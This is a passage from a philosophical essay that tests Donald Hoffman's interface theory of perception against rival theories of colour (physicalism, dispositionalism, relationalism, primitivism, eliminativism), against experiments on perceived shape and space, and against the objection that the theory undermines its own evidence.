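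Metamers, which are surfaces that look the same colour but have different reflectances, rule out the simplest version of the view, on which each colour is a single reflectance. Nothing in physics would single out one of their reflectances as the colour. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify colours with types of reflectance, so that metamers share a colour because their reflectances belong to the same type. The reflectances in a type have little in common physically, but that doesn't make the types unreal, just as some objects were small enough to fit through a letterbox before anyone had made one. By this reasoning, rubies were red before there were people.

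Byrne and Hilbert make another adjustment for traffic lights and glasses of beer, which emit or transmit light but reflect little of it. They replace reflectance with "productance", which is all the light leaving an object as a proportion of the light falling on it. A lamp that reflects a tenth of the red light and emits 50 units has a productance of 0.6 for red when 100 units fall on it, and 5.1 when 10 units do. The definition covers these cases, but it groups together very different physical processes because their results look alike to us.

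Critics such as the philosopher C. L. Hardin object that reflectances aren't related to one another as colours are. Purple looks more like blue than like green, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but graphs of the reflectances don't show these relations. Byrne and Hilbert reply that we see objects as having proportions of four hue magnitudes. An orange object might look 60% red and 40% yellow, and a purple one 55% red and 45% blue. Purple then resembles blue because both contain the blue magnitude. They take each magnitude to be a physical property. An object has some of the red magnitude, for instance, if under light that is equally strong at all wavelengths it would reflect light that stimulates L cones more than M cones.

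This answers the objection by describing surfaces in terms of their effects on human cones, which brings physicalists close to Hoffman. Physicalists can still say that the relations among our colours match relations among surfaces. But Hoffman and colleagues ask whether percepts preserve structure intrinsic to the world, and a structure that only a human eye would pick out seems a poor candidate. The two sides disagree partly about how natural a relation in the world has to be before matching it counts as seeing truly.

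Byrne and Hilbert hold that every surface belongs to infinitely many types of reflectance, so a goldfish and a human can see the same thing as having different colours without either being wrong. One such type is reflecting light as either a red or a green berry does. A creature that sees the berries as gred would then be seeing correctly, since they really are gred. Evolution could produce such creatures everywhere without refuting physicalism about colour. But this standard for seeing truly is very easy to meet, and most of Hoffman's winning creatures would meet it.

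Differences among normal perceivers are harder for physicalists to explain. If two people pick different chips as unique green, at most one is right, unless a chip can be two shades at once, such as unique green and bluish green. Byrne and Hilbert accept that most people misperceive exact shades, but maintain that people are usually right that green things are green. They also admit that no independent test could identify the unique green chip. They defend the claim that there is one by comparing it to knowing that Professor Plum has been murdered without knowing who did it. However, a body would be evidence of the murder, whereas the only evidence that some chip is unique green is that different chips look unique green to different people.

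Hoffman disagrees with physicalists mainly because he thinks surfaces and light belong to our interface. His formal model still contains something like the types of reflectance that they identify with colours. In the model, a definite set of world states produces each colour percept, and the set's members may be as varied as metamers are. A physicalist willing to drop the word "reflectance" could identify redness with the set that produces red percepts. Hoffman would reply that the only thing we know its members have in common is that they look red to us.

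### Colours as powers and relations

Dispositionalists think that a lemon is yellow because it has the power to look yellow to ordinary people in daylight, which is close to Locke's account of secondary qualities. On this view, an unseen lemon is still yellow, as we ordinarily say, because it still has that power. The view also explains why someone who has never seen colours can't fully understand what yellow is. The philosopher Mark Johnston defends it as the best available compromise. He thinks we also believe that seeing a canary reveals the whole nature of its yellow, and that we must give up this belief to keep our other beliefs about colour.

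The definition is circular. If "looks red" means "looks to be red", and being red is being disposed to look red, then a tomato looks red if it looks to be disposed to look to be disposed to look red, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) describes several ways to avoid this regress, including the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's proposal to define the disposition by a quality of the visual field, red*, which is distinct from redness. The definition's reference to "ordinary people" is harder to solve, because normal perceivers differ so much that any choice of a standard observer seems arbitrary.

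Byrne and Hilbert also raise a challenge to dispositionalism that they trace to Berkeley. Green things are disposed to look green, but square things are also disposed to look square, and few people conclude that squareness is only a power to look square. Dispositionalists must therefore explain why perceivers belong in the account of colour but not of shape. Hoffman avoids this problem by treating shape and colour alike, which most dispositionalists would reject.

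On the theory that a lemon's yellowness is its power to look yellow, physical objects have causal powers. Hoffman denies this, so he can't accept the theory as it stands. But in his model, states of the world do have causal powers, because they produce our percepts. He could consistently say that when we see yellow, something independent of us has the power to make creatures like us see yellow, as long as he doesn't identify that thing with the lemon.

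Relationalists try to do without a standard observer. Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, defends this view at length. He is the same Jonathan Cohen who objected that Hoffman never specifies what percepts represent. His argument starts from identical strips of colour placed on different backgrounds. On a yellowish background the strip looks lighter and greener, and on a greenish background it looks darker and yellower. Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, considers three possibilities:

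- Neither experience is accurate. Since similar variation occurs even in the best viewing conditions, we would have to conclude that hardly anyone ever sees a colour correctly.
- One experience is accurate and the other isn't. Any fact about one that seems to favour it has a counterpart in the other, so the choice would be arbitrary.
- Both are accurate, which Cohen thinks is the most reasonable option.

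If colours are relations, we and Lewandowsky's creature can both see the berries accurately. Aristotle was Alexander's teacher but not Cleopatra's, and these facts don't conflict. Similarly, a strip can be greenish for the same person against one background and yellowish against another. The berries would be red for us and gred for the creature.

Cohen argues that people can still be wrong about colours. Under the sodium lamps in a car park, for example, a car may look grey to you, and in his view it really is grey for you in that light. But if you don't notice the odd lighting and conclude that the car is grey for ordinary people in ordinary light, your belief is false. He thinks ordinary colour words are used in this broader sense, so two people can still disagree about whether a car is grey.

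Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, argue that Cohen's theory has "insuperable" problems. Physicalists can also resist his argument by saying that one experience is accurate because the strip has the colour it appears to have, even if nobody can tell which experience that is. Cohen replies that this only states what "accurate" means and doesn't explain why the strip has one colour rather than the other. He has the stronger case about exact shades, but his argument is weaker for broad categories like red and green, on which most people agree.

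Of these theories, relationalism has the closest parallel in Hoffman's mathematics. Cohen's colours depend on the kind of perceiver and the circumstances, while Hoffman's payoffs depend on the kind of creature, its condition and its action. A berry can be gred for one species and red for another, just as it can be food for one and poison for the other. Cohen concludes from this dependence that many different colour percepts can all be true, but Hoffman doesn't count a relation between a creature and the world as a state of the world that a percept could get right.

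### Colours as simple qualities

Primitivists such as John Campbell and Keith Allen think that physicalists and dispositionalists both leave out colour itself. When we look at a ripe lemon, we seem to see a simple quality spread over its skin, which looks like neither a reflectance nor a power to affect us. Primitivists say that the lemon has exactly this quality. Allen's main argument, quoted in Mizrahi (2022), is that colours seem to stay the same as viewing conditions change, and that the best explanation is that they are independent of our minds.

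We can explain why a lemon looks yellow by the structure of its skin, the light and the visual system, without appealing to a simple quality of yellowness. Allen replies that events can have explanations at several levels, so the yellowness and the microscopic structure can both explain the experience, as a stone's weight and the motion of its atoms might both explain a broken window. His critics answer that we can see how a solid object's behaviour follows from that of its atoms, whereas nothing comparable connects reflectance with a simple quality.

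Allen also accepts that one object can have many colours at once, because he doesn't want to say that every species except ours sees colours wrongly. The berries would then be both red and gred. A relationalist can easily accept this, since an object stands in more relations when there are more perceivers. For a primitivist, it means that the berry's skin has a separate simple quality for every kind of visual system that sees it correctly.

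Hoffman agrees with primitivists about how colours look. His scrambling theorem treats the quality of a red experience as distinct from all its relations, which is very close to their idea of a simple quality. But he places this quality in the perceiver's mind, where it doesn't have to be among the causes of a berry's appearance.

### Surfaces without colours

Eliminativists think nothing in front of our eyes has the colours we seem to see. Many colour scientists agree, including Palmer, the textbook author whose view of accurate vision Hoffman attacks. Palmer calls colour "a psychological property of our visual experiences". Hardin argues for eliminativism on the grounds that perceivers differ. If you and a colleague choose different chips as unique green, he thinks only a convention could settle which of you is right. In *Physicalism and objective colour*, Levine (1998) summarises Hardin's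 position as the view that there are chromatic experiences but no coloured objects.

The philosophers Paul Boghossian and David Velleman give this view a more specific form, called projectivism. They hold that colours belong to regions of our visual field and that we mistakenly see them as qualities of external things. Byrne and Hilbert object that an experience of a tomato is no more red than the word "red" is, so nothing in the mind has the right colour to project. The philosopher Adam Pautz avoids the problem by saying that nothing is reddish, in the mind or outside it. On his view, we represent tomatoes as having a property that nothing has, as someone might represent a horse as a unicorn.

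Hoffman is closest to these philosophers, and agrees with them that surfaces aren't coloured as they look. His desktop comparison suggests projectivism, since the icon on the screen is blue although the file isn't. Pautz's version fits better with his claim that percepts are symbols, because a symbol for red need not be red.

The usual objection to eliminativism is that colour words work well. People sort fruit, obey traffic lights and match curtains by colour, which would be surprising if all their beliefs about colour were false. Eliminativists answer that these practices only require things to appear coloured in a regular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chess, which we can play as well with red and yellow pieces as with black and white ones, because we only need a reliable contrast. Some eliminativists recommend treating colour talk as a useful fiction.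 Hoffman can add that natural selection produced the fiction because it was useful.

Hoffman disagrees with eliminativists about what exists if colours do not. Hardin denies that the chips are green, but he still believes in chips, light and eyes, and he uses differences among eyes to explain why people choose different chips. For Hoffman, all of these are icons. When Hoffman and colleagues cite metamers and Hardin's remarks about them, they borrow an argument that assumes lights and surfaces have definite physical properties. Within the interface theory, metamers are icons that look the same to the naked eye but differ when measured with a spectrometer.

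David Chalmers argues that colour experience can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another. In a 2006 essay he imagines a Garden of Eden in which apples had the simple, perfect redness they appear to have, and people perceived it directly. Then people noticed that the same apple looked different at different times, and they learned from science that light and nerve cells could explain their experiences without perfect redness. We no longer live in Eden, but our experiences still present the world as if we did. He concludes that our experience of a ripe apple is not perfectly veridical, because nothing is perfectly red, but that it can be veridical in an ordinary sense if the apple has the property that normally causes such experiences.

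Chalmers's distinction between perfect and ordinary veridicality would be useful to Hoffman, who judges percepts by only one standard of truth and finds that they fail it. He could say that no percept is perfectly veridical but that most are veridical in the ordinary sense, because the usual world states cause them. Chalmers's main difficulty is saying which property ordinary redness is, and he faces the same questions about metamers and normal observers as physicalists do. Hoffman would have to identify ordinary redness with an unknown condition of the world.

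### Colour as a way of seeing

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta holds that colours are properties of the interactions between objects and minds, rather than belonging to one or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and the vision scientist Frederick Kingdom explain that seeing colours means "seeing in a colourful way", just as dancing a waltz is a way of dancing. She supports the view with research on what colour vision does. Shevell and Kingdom report that differences in wavelength help us to perceive shape and texture and to separate objects from their backgrounds, as well as to see hue. If the visual system uses wavelength for all these purposes, it seems wrong to say that its job is to detect colours.

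Her view has trouble with the tomato in the closed refrigerator, because nobody is interacting with it and so there is no interaction to be red. She can say that it would take part in a red way of seeing if someone opened the door, but this is almost what dispositionalists mean by calling it red. She also has to explain why red seems to be on the tomato, when a waltz seems to be something the dancers do.

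Hoffman readily accepts that consequence, since he thinks no tomato is in the refrigerator when nobody looks. His perception-decision-action loop also resembles Chirimuuta's account, because in both, a percept is part of a continuing exchange between a creature and its surroundings. But the interactions she describes involve objects and brains that exist independently of perception and that scientists can study. In Hoffman's loop, the creature interacts with the world W, and the brain is also an icon.

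### Payoffs or surfaces?

Both Hoffman and the physicalists can explain colour constancy in the berry world. A nutritious berry is as nutritious at dusk as at noon, so a creature whose colour experiences follow payoffs needs them to stay the same when the light changes. However, our constancy extends to things that don't matter to us, such as plastic buckets and painted walls, as we would expect if the visual system estimates reflectance in general. This is only modest evidence against payoff tuning, because a general mechanism may be simpler to evolve than one that works only for food.

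The way we group things by colour is stronger evidence against the idea that our colours mark payoffs, as gred and byellue do. If our colours did, foods of similar worth would look alike and things of very different worth would look different. But ripe bananas, strawberries and plums differ in colour, and strawberries are the same colour as blood and some poisonous berries and clays. Colour helps us choose food because we learn which colours go with which foods. Hoffman can reply that we use colour for many purposes, so no single payoff should explain it. But the simulations with many goals suggest that a perceiver with many purposes preserves more of the world's distinctions.

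Some philosophers object to physicalism about colour on evolutionary grounds. They argue that animals need to find food and mates, and that reflectances matter to them only as a means to those ends, so selection would not have produced a system for detecting reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert compare this with arguing that flight could not evolve because being off the ground is no advantage in itself. Flying helps an animal find food and escape danger, and detecting reflectance could help it recognise things in just as many ways. The comparison is convincing, because the payoffs of an ability explain why it spreads but don't settle what it detects.

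Work on primates supports a division of this kind. In 1989 the vision scientist John Mollon suggested that three-cone vision in primates evolved together with coloured fruits, because the animals get food and spread the plants' seeds. Researchers can test part of this idea in some American monkey species, whose members have either two or three types of cone. Amanda Melin and her colleagues reported in 2017 that wild capuchins with three types were faster at eating fruits that stand out better from leaves in three-cone vision. An earlier long-term study of capuchins had found no sign that females with three types raised more offspring. The feeding benefit is therefore well supported, but its effect on fitness is less certain.

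Researchers have also proposed explanations other than fruit. Mark Changizi and his colleagues argued in 2006 that our L and M cones are well suited to detecting changes in the blood under bare skin, which could reveal another animal's emotions or health. Another possibility is that red-green vision helped primates find young, reddish leaves. All these proposals explain why primates became sensitive to particular differences in reflected light, and in that sense payoffs did shape our colours. None of them implies that we see fruit, faces and leaves of equal value as the same colour. Once primates had the extra cone type, they could distinguish red from green in everything, including things that had no effect on fitness.

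The relations among our colours fit Hoffman's theory better than the distinctions between them do. Violet light looks slightly reddish, although it lies at the opposite end of the spectrum from red, so we experience hues as a circle while physicists measure wavelength along a line. Physicalists can also describe a circular structure in cone stimulation, but it is a fact about surfaces only in relation to eyes like ours. The circle doesn't follow payoffs either, since things with similar hues needn't be similarly good to eat, so Hoffman needs a further step to claim it as support.

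## Does what holds for colour hold for shape and space?

Most vision scientists are hybrid realists, who hold that a tomato is round whether or not anyone looks at it but red only to a perceiver. Hoffman has to persuade them that roundness depends on a perceiver too. Several philosophers argued for this long before him.

### Berkeley, Leibniz and Kant

In 1710 and 1713, George Berkeley turned Locke's arguments about secondary qualities against the primary ones. Locke had noted that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, and concluded that the warmth isn't in the water. Berkeley replied that size and shape vary too. A mite's foot is almost invisible to us but must look a fair size to the mite, and something that looks smooth and round to the naked eye looks rough and angular through a microscope. He also thought that nobody can imagine a shape with no colour or other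 felt quality, so shape must exist where colour does, in the mind. And he held that an idea can resemble only another idea.

The argument from variation is weaker for shape than for taste. A coin looks elliptical from an angle, but its appearance changes as we walk round it just as a round coin's should, so the different views fit together into one shape. An oyster's taste to someone who loves oysters and its taste to someone who hates them don't fit together in this way. Berkeley's point about resemblance is stronger, but perception could still be right about structure without resembling its object, just as the coordinates of a box's corners can be correct without resembling a box.

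Leibniz wrote in 1686 that size, figure and motion "stand for something imaginary relative to our perceptions", and that colour and heat do so to a greater extent. Kant observed in 1783 that people already granted that heat, colour and taste belong to appearances and not to things in themselves. He extended this to place, extension and space, and claimed that nobody could give a reason against doing so. His own reason was that we know geometry with certainty before any observation, which he thought possible only if space is a form that our minds give to experience. In the nineteenth century Adolf Trendelenburg objected that Kant had overlooked the possibility that space is both a form our minds impose and a feature of things as they are.

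Hoffman argues that what holds for colour also holds for shape, because natural selection acts on our perceptions of both in the same way. If selection tunes both to payoffs, and payoffs rarely preserve the world's structure, he sees no reason why shape should be an exception. Trendelenburg's objection to Kant applies to Hoffman as well, because the space we perceive could have evolved to serve our needs and might still match a space in the world.

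### Rulers and witnesses

The obvious way to defend the view that we perceive shape accurately is to measure an object and ask someone else to check. Hoffman's general reply is that rulers measure only our interface, which all humans share.

Hoffman and colleagues also point out that percepts often disagree with measurements. The sun, the moon and the stars all look about equally far away, although the sun is almost 400 times as far away as the moon, and Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the sun, is more than 250,000 times as far away as the sun.

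These two replies don't work well together. If rulers only tell us about our interface, a disagreement between eye and ruler doesn't show that the eye is wrong about the world. The disagreements count only against someone who trusts rulers, and that person can treat the eye as a rough instrument that rulers correct. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist who commented on the theory for the Psychonomic Society's website, takes this view. He says evolution made us sensitive to nearby shapes and relative motion, and he counts our failure to see a cloud's true size as a limitation of perception, not as evidence that perception is false. He also asks what the Earth would have to look like for us to see it as round. A small part of a very large ball looks just as the ground does now.

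Agreement among observers doesn't prove that they perceive the world accurately either, according to Hoffman and colleagues, since all flies agree that dung tastes great. But agreement about a house is harder to reach, because one person sees the front and another sees the back. Their percepts differ, yet their reports fit together into one building.

Bertrand Russell used a similar fact in 1912. The shape of a marching regiment looks different from different places, but the men appear in the same order from all of them. Russell concluded that we should regard the order as true of physical space, and the apparent shape as corresponding to physical space only as far as is needed to preserve the order. On this argument, whatever stays the same from every viewpoint belongs to the world.

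### A symmetry that the world need not have

Hoffman and colleagues answer Russell with the Invention of Symmetry theorem. It concerns a group of actions, meaning a set of actions that we can combine and undo, such as the quarter turns of a dial. A thing has the group's symmetry if the actions combine on it according to the group's rules. For example, four quarter turns leave the dial as it was.

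Let P be the map from world states to percepts, and let g be any action in the group. The theorem assumes that the actions combine properly on the percepts and can lead from any percept to any other. It also assumes that

P(g · w) = g · P(w)

The theorem assumes that acting on the world and then looking gives the same percept as applying the action directly to the percept. It shows that the world the observer measures will then have the group's symmetry, whether or not the real world does.

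To prove this, Hoffman and colleagues sort the world states into sets, one for each percept. An action must move every state in one set into the set for the next percept, but it can move each state to any member of that set. The changes in percepts then follow the group's structure exactly, whichever members the states move to.

Suppose a creature lives on a spiral staircase and can see only which way it is facing. Each quarter turn to the right also takes it up one step, and each quarter turn to the left takes it down one.

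| Quarter turns to the right | What the creature sees | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | Step 0 |
| 1 | East | Step 1 |
| 2 | South | Step 2 |
| 3 | West | Step 3 |
| 4 | North | Step 4 |

The creature concludes that four turns change nothing and that three turns to the right are the same as one to the left. Both are true of its percepts but false of its world, where it ends up four steps from where it thinks it is. In one of the authors' own examples, a single action switches between two percepts, and a hidden counter goes up by three with every two actions. The creature thinks that acting twice restores everything, but no state of its world ever recurs.

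Physicists describe space-time by a group of this kind, the Poincaré group, which consists of shifts in space and time, rotations, and changes from one steady speed to another. If a creature's actions rearrange its percepts according to this group, the creature will perceive space-time even if the world has none. Hoffman and colleagues call this corollary the Invention of Space-Time theorem.

Russell's argument infers a real symmetry from a perceived one, and the theorem shows that this inference is invalid. It doesn't show that the world lacks the symmetry. In another example the action changes only the percept, as if the staircase were flat, so the world does share the symmetry. The creature's percepts would be the same whether or not the world had it. To argue that the world probably lacks space, Hoffman has to return to the theorems on payoff functions, which assume that all payoff functions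 are equally likely.

The condition P(g · w) = g · P(w) also constrains the world. On the staircase, when the creature turns, the states in which it faces north really become states in which it faces east. So if we sort the world's states by the percepts they cause, the resulting sets have the symmetry even though the individual states don't. Hoffman can reply that this is an odd way to divide the world, which only this perceiver would pick out. The same question came up with colours as types of reflectance, where a relation was real but only a human eye would single it out.

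Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a creature might divide the world in this way because the payoff is roughly constant within each set and different between sets. Perceived space might then represent how much fitness a creature loses by moving about, so that a tree looks far away because reaching it would take a lot of energy. This doesn't fit the geometry of space very well. Climbing from a valley to a hilltop takes much more energy than coming down, but the distance is the same both ways. Hoffman and colleagues also speculate that evolution might lead perceivers towards symmetrical structures, which need less information and computation, but they offer this only as a conjecture that someone might one day prove.

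### How accurately do we see shape?

Experiments can compare perceived shape with measured shape, and hybrid realists expect the two to match fairly well. They can't test percepts this way against a world that has no measurable shapes.

Koenderink, Koenderink-van Doorn and colleagues (2010), in *Visual rays are parallel*, found large mismatches between the perceived and actual orientation of objects in pictures. People saw objects as parallel when each had the same orientation relative to the viewer's line of sight to it, which produced errors of up to 100 degrees. In a wide-angle picture of three identical busts that all face the same way, for example, the outer two look turned.

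A later experiment found smaller errors. Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans (2024), in *Varieties of pictorial vision*, showed 93 people a picture of two puppets on a large screen 25 centimetres away and asked them to turn the puppets until they looked each other straight in the eye. Nobody chose the geometrically correct position, and the errors ranged from about 8 to 53 degrees. Koenderink and his colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to the task.

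The same people adjusted a drawing of a wire cube seen face on, which looks like a small square inside a larger one. From 25 centimetres away, a cube with 25-centimetre edges should have a back square half as wide as the front one, while a cube with 10-centimetre edges should have a back square 71% as wide. People tended to choose much the same proportion whatever the size, but different people preferred different proportions. Many pairs of people would therefore disagree about which drawing looks like a cube, which weakens the argument from agreement among observers, regardless of Hoffman's reply to it.

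Pictures that fill most of the view are unusual, so errors with real objects matter more. Cuijpers, Kappers and Koenderink, in *Large systematic deviations in visual parallelism*, asked people to set two real bars parallel, and the settings were also far from parallel. Kappers had earlier found systematic errors when people judged by touch whether things were parallel. Erkelens (2015), in *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles*, used the rails of a straight railway track, which seem to converge in the distance. The angle that people saw between the rails was 27% to 83% of the angle in the image on the retina. It would have been 0% if they had seen the true layout and 100% if they had seen only the flat image. By Erkelens's calculation, rails at the angles people reported would meet within six metres, although the track looks much longer.

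Some spatial structure survives these distortions. According to *Perspective Space as a Model for Distance and Size Perception*, line segments that are aligned in physical space look aligned, but parallel lines that run away from us don't look parallel. The distortions also depend on the task. Koenderink's group found one pattern of errors when people pointed at targets or lined up rods, and another when they set rods parallel. *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception* reports that such results led some researchers to doubt that we have a single visual space, but it attributes the results to higher-level thinking interfering with the judgements.

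On the other side, Zygmunt Pizlo and his collaborators compare perception without veridicality to physics without the conservation laws. Pizlo's theory explains how we could see solid shapes correctly even though the image in one eye fits infinitely many solids. Many objects, such as animals and chairs, have two matching halves. When we see such an object at an angle, we see the matching features from different directions, so a single image contains almost as much information as two views. The visual system can work out the shape by assuming symmetry. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* describes an experiment in which three people judged whether two shapes were the same. With symmetrical solids, they did reliably better than chance even with one eye closed.

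That experiment shows that people can tell shapes apart, which they could do even if every shape looked too flat. Yu, Petrov and Todd (2021) tested for this distortion in *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments*. Thirteen people stretched or squashed one solid in depth until it matched another, which appeared 70, 150 or 230 centimetres away. The same solid looked flatter when it was farther away. Distance accounted for 63% of the variation in each person's settings, and symmetry for less than 1%, even though the solids met the conditions that Pizlo's group had set for its model.

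The evidence counts against the claim that we see shapes just as they are, but it gives little support to a strict interface. The creature that sees very small and very large amounts of water as the same colour has lost the order of the amounts. These experiments found no comparable loss. Perceived depth shrinks gradually with distance, and aligned things still look aligned. Pizlo's theory also faces an objection from Hoffman's theorem, because on his theory the visual system assumes symmetry, and we can't confirm that assumption by looking. Pizlo can answer that measurements confirm it, but that returns us to the dispute about rulers.

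Lupyan argues that perception is "true enough" by looking at what we use shape for. He imagines creatures that care only whether a tower of blocks will fall. By Hoffman's reasoning, any two stable towers should look identical to them, however different their shapes. We notice at once whether a tower is stable, but we also see how many blocks it has and which way it will topple. Similarly, plastic hamburgers five and ten feet wide are equally useless for eating, but they look different because one is larger and heavier. Hoffman and colleagues had suggested that evolution groups similar goals into clusters and gives each cluster its own kind of percept. That might explain why sight differs from taste, but seeing shape serves so many goals that its cluster would be very large, and simulations with many goals favour veridical strategies.

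### Bees and bats

Robert Worden argues in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* that movement gives animals a particularly strong reason to get space right. An animal has to control its limbs at every waking moment, and a bad mistake can kill it. The geometry of space has also stayed the same for more than 500 million years, while predators and foods have come and gone. In a companion paper, *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024), he adds that an animal's burrow and food sources have fixed locations that obey ordinary plane geometry, so an internal map that departs far from that geometry will lead the animal astray.

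Worden also wrote a program that calculates how accurate such a model could be. A bee sees the direction of a flower to within about two degrees but doesn't see its distance. If the bee flies 20 centimetres sideways and the flower's direction changes by about 11 degrees, the flower must be about a metre away. Each new sighting narrows the estimate further, as long as the flower hasn't moved. A bat can work out how far away a thing is from the delay of its echo, and the angle between the thing and the bat's line of flight from the change in the echo's pitch. These place the thing somewhere on a circle, and the circles from successive echoes cross near its true position. Once the animal has such a model, it can also notice which things really are moving while it moves itself.

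Small memory errors make the model much less accurate. In one run, random memory errors of 2.5% raised the average error in position from about 2% of an object's distance to about 30%. Worden expects neurons to make errors of more than 10% in the time available, so by his own calculation neurons alone couldn't maintain the accurate model he thinks animals have. He proposes that a physical wave in the brain stores the positions instead. His evidence for the wave is indirect and comes mostly from anatomy, such as the rounded shape of the thalamus. Animals might instead rely on rougher models and shortcuts, and he accepts that they use shortcuts for some motion detection.

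Worden's program also places its bees in a three-dimensional world from the start, so it can't show that the real world has three dimensions. But Hoffman's games also assume a world, with territories that contain definite amounts of water, and he uses them to test whether selection favours seeing those amounts correctly. It is just as legitimate to assume space and test whether selection favours seeing it correctly. Worden gives good reasons to think that selection would favour fairly accurate spatial perception in a spatial world. If so, Hoffman can't say that selection works against veridical percepts whatever the world is like.

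### Touch, sight and prediction

We can both see and feel the shape of a cup, so the two senses can correct each other. Touch can't correct our estimate of the cup's colour, which we perceive only by sight. Suppose a cup looks eight centimetres wide and feels nine, and each estimate has a typical error of one centimetre. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate is 8.5 centimetres, with a typical error of about 0.7. Worden's model combines sources in this way and could add hearing and the felt position of the limbs.

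Hoffman can reply that sight and touch are parts of the same interface. When we drag a file to the trash, we may see the icon vanish and hear paper crumple, though there is no paper in the computer. But the icon's vanishing and the sound occur together because a single event in the computer triggers both, whereas what we see matches what we feel for countless objects, including ones with shapes nobody has encountered before. Whatever causes both percepts must therefore vary in as many ways as the shapes we can both see and feel, though it need not resemble them.

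The agreement between sight and touch doesn't seem to be innate. In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere without touching them. In 2011 Richard Held and his colleagues reported on five young people in India who had gained sight through surgery. At first they did little better than chance at recognising by sight a shape they had just felt, but some improved greatly within days. They seem to have discovered how the two senses correspond, which they could do only because the correspondence was regular.

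Shape also lets us predict the results of things we have never tried. We can work out from the shapes of a sofa and a doorway that the sofa will go through if we tip it on its end. Hoffman and colleagues explain successful prediction by their perception-decision-action loop, which covers actions that the creature or its ancestors have tried. For the creature to predict the results of new combinations of actions, the relations among its percepts must match the way the results of its actions combine. The condition in the Invention of Symmetry theorem guarantees such a match, so Hoffman's account of perceived space already includes it. Relations among colours are much less useful for prediction. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, which helps us guess how mixed paints will look to people but gives us almost no help in predicting what an orange object will do.

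Shape therefore has a kind of support that colour lacks, but the support is only for the relations among shapes, not for a resemblance between the roundness we see or feel and the world. A hybrid realist can accept this and say that a spatial world is the simplest explanation of why these relations hold across sight and touch and in new predictions. Hoffman can reply that a non-spatial world might respond to all our movements as if it were spatial. No experiment that relies on our movements and percepts could distinguish the two worlds, so his case against space depends on whether the evolutionary argument makes a spatial world improbable.

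## Does the theory undermine its own evidence?

Hoffman's case against shape and space depends on the theory of evolution. Biologists support that theory with fossils, DNA, breeding experiments and observations of animals competing for food, and they perceive all of these as objects or events in space and time. Several critics have objected that Hoffman's conclusion destroys the evidence for his own premise. The argument goes as follows:

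1. Hoffman assumes that natural selection shaped our senses.
2. Our reasons for believing this come from observations of organisms, fossils and resources.
3. These observations are good reasons only if they show, at least roughly, what happens in the world.
4. If Hoffman is right, they don't show this, because our percepts preserve none of the world's structure beyond what probability needs, and no organism, fossil or resource exists unperceived.
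5. So if Hoffman is right, we have no good reason to believe that natural selection shaped our senses.

Some critics also say that the theory contradicts itself. Others object that its evolutionary models contain food and water, which Hoffman says don't exist when no one perceives them. He can answer both objections more easily than the objection that the theory undermines its own evidence.

### Is the theory a paradox?

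Hoffman relies on perception to show that perception isn't true to the world. This can look like the paradox "This sentence is false," which is false if it is true and true if it is false. John Hummel called the theory self-contradictory in his commentary for the Psychonomic Society.

A claim can undermine its own support without being false. If a witness testifies that he was too drunk to remember anything reliably, we have reason to doubt all his testimony, including that statement, but he may well have been drunk.

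Leslie Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, tries to make the contradiction exact. He lists three propositions that he thinks can't all be true:

- Perception supports the claim that perception evolved by natural selection.
- Perception evolved by natural selection.
- Natural selection generically drives true perceptions to extinction.

Hoffman accepts all three. In a reply that Allan quotes, Hoffman and Prakash say they are only working out what the theory of evolution predicts, and that those predictions are testable. Allan answers that testable predictions don't remove a contradiction. He is right, but his three propositions contradict one another only if we add that non-veridical perceptions can't be evidence for anything. The beep of a metal detector doesn't resemble a coin or preserve its shape, but it is a good reason to believe there is metal in the ground. So there is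 no paradox. However, we trust the beep because people have dug and found metal, and on Hoffman's theory nobody can check perceptions against the reality behind the interface.

### The water in the models

Allan also objects that the simulations describe particular organisms in particular environments, so their results are worthless if the world contains no such things, however good the mathematics is. He finds it absurd that Hoffman, whose own species supposedly sees no "true facts", judges which simulated creatures see them. He adds that Hoffman's team ran the models on physical computers and discussed them on physical telephones.

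Hoffman and colleagues give a good answer about the simulated worlds in their reply to commentaries. They leave W, the set of world states, arbitrary and ask which strategies selection favours in almost all possible worlds. "Water" is only a label for numbers from 0 to 100, and the creatures would fare the same if the label were "widgets". The programmer made up the simulated world, so he doesn't need accurate senses to know what is in it. Relying on computers is no great problem either, since we trust a pocket calculator without thinking that the numerals on its display resemble anything inside it.

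Critics can also ask why we should trust our reasoning, since it evolved too. In the manuscript of their main paper, Hoffman and colleagues answer that their results concern perception and that researchers must study each mental faculty separately. They suggest that selection might favour accurate logic and arithmetic. For example, a creature that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain would stake 6 points on a bet that returns 10 if it rains, and another 6 on a bet that returns 10 if it doesn't. It would lose 2 points whatever the weather. Creatures that reason consistently avoid such sets of bets, which are called Dutch books. This advantage doesn't depend on what the world is like, because it comes from how payoffs add up.

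This is a plausible reason to trust the proofs, but it doesn't help with the premises that come from observation, as Allan points out. For instance, Prakash and his co-authors cite the best ranges of oxygen and glucose, which people discovered using their senses and instruments. Counting all possible payoff functions avoids any such premise, but only by assuming that all the functions are equally likely.

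The models also require something in the world that makes copies of itself. The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis, in *An Encounter with Radical Darwinitis*, goes further and says that natural selection needs space and time, because predators must be some distance from their prey and offspring must come after their parents. That is true of natural selection as biology textbooks describe it, but the mathematics needs less. In the replicator equation, players meet at random and there are no distances. The equation does contain time, but the argument only needs generations to follow one another in order, and Hoffman's formal definition of a perceiving agent already includes a counter that orders its percepts. So Hoffman can drop space from the models, but not copying, competition or succession.

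Tallis's other examples are harder for Hoffman. Tallis quotes Hoffman as saying both that "eons of natural selection" shaped human vision and that there was no sun before there were creatures to see it. Biologists think that life on Earth evolved in sunlight for billions of years before anything had eyes. Hoffman has to replace this history with one in which something else played the sun's role.

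### Can non-veridical percepts support a theory?

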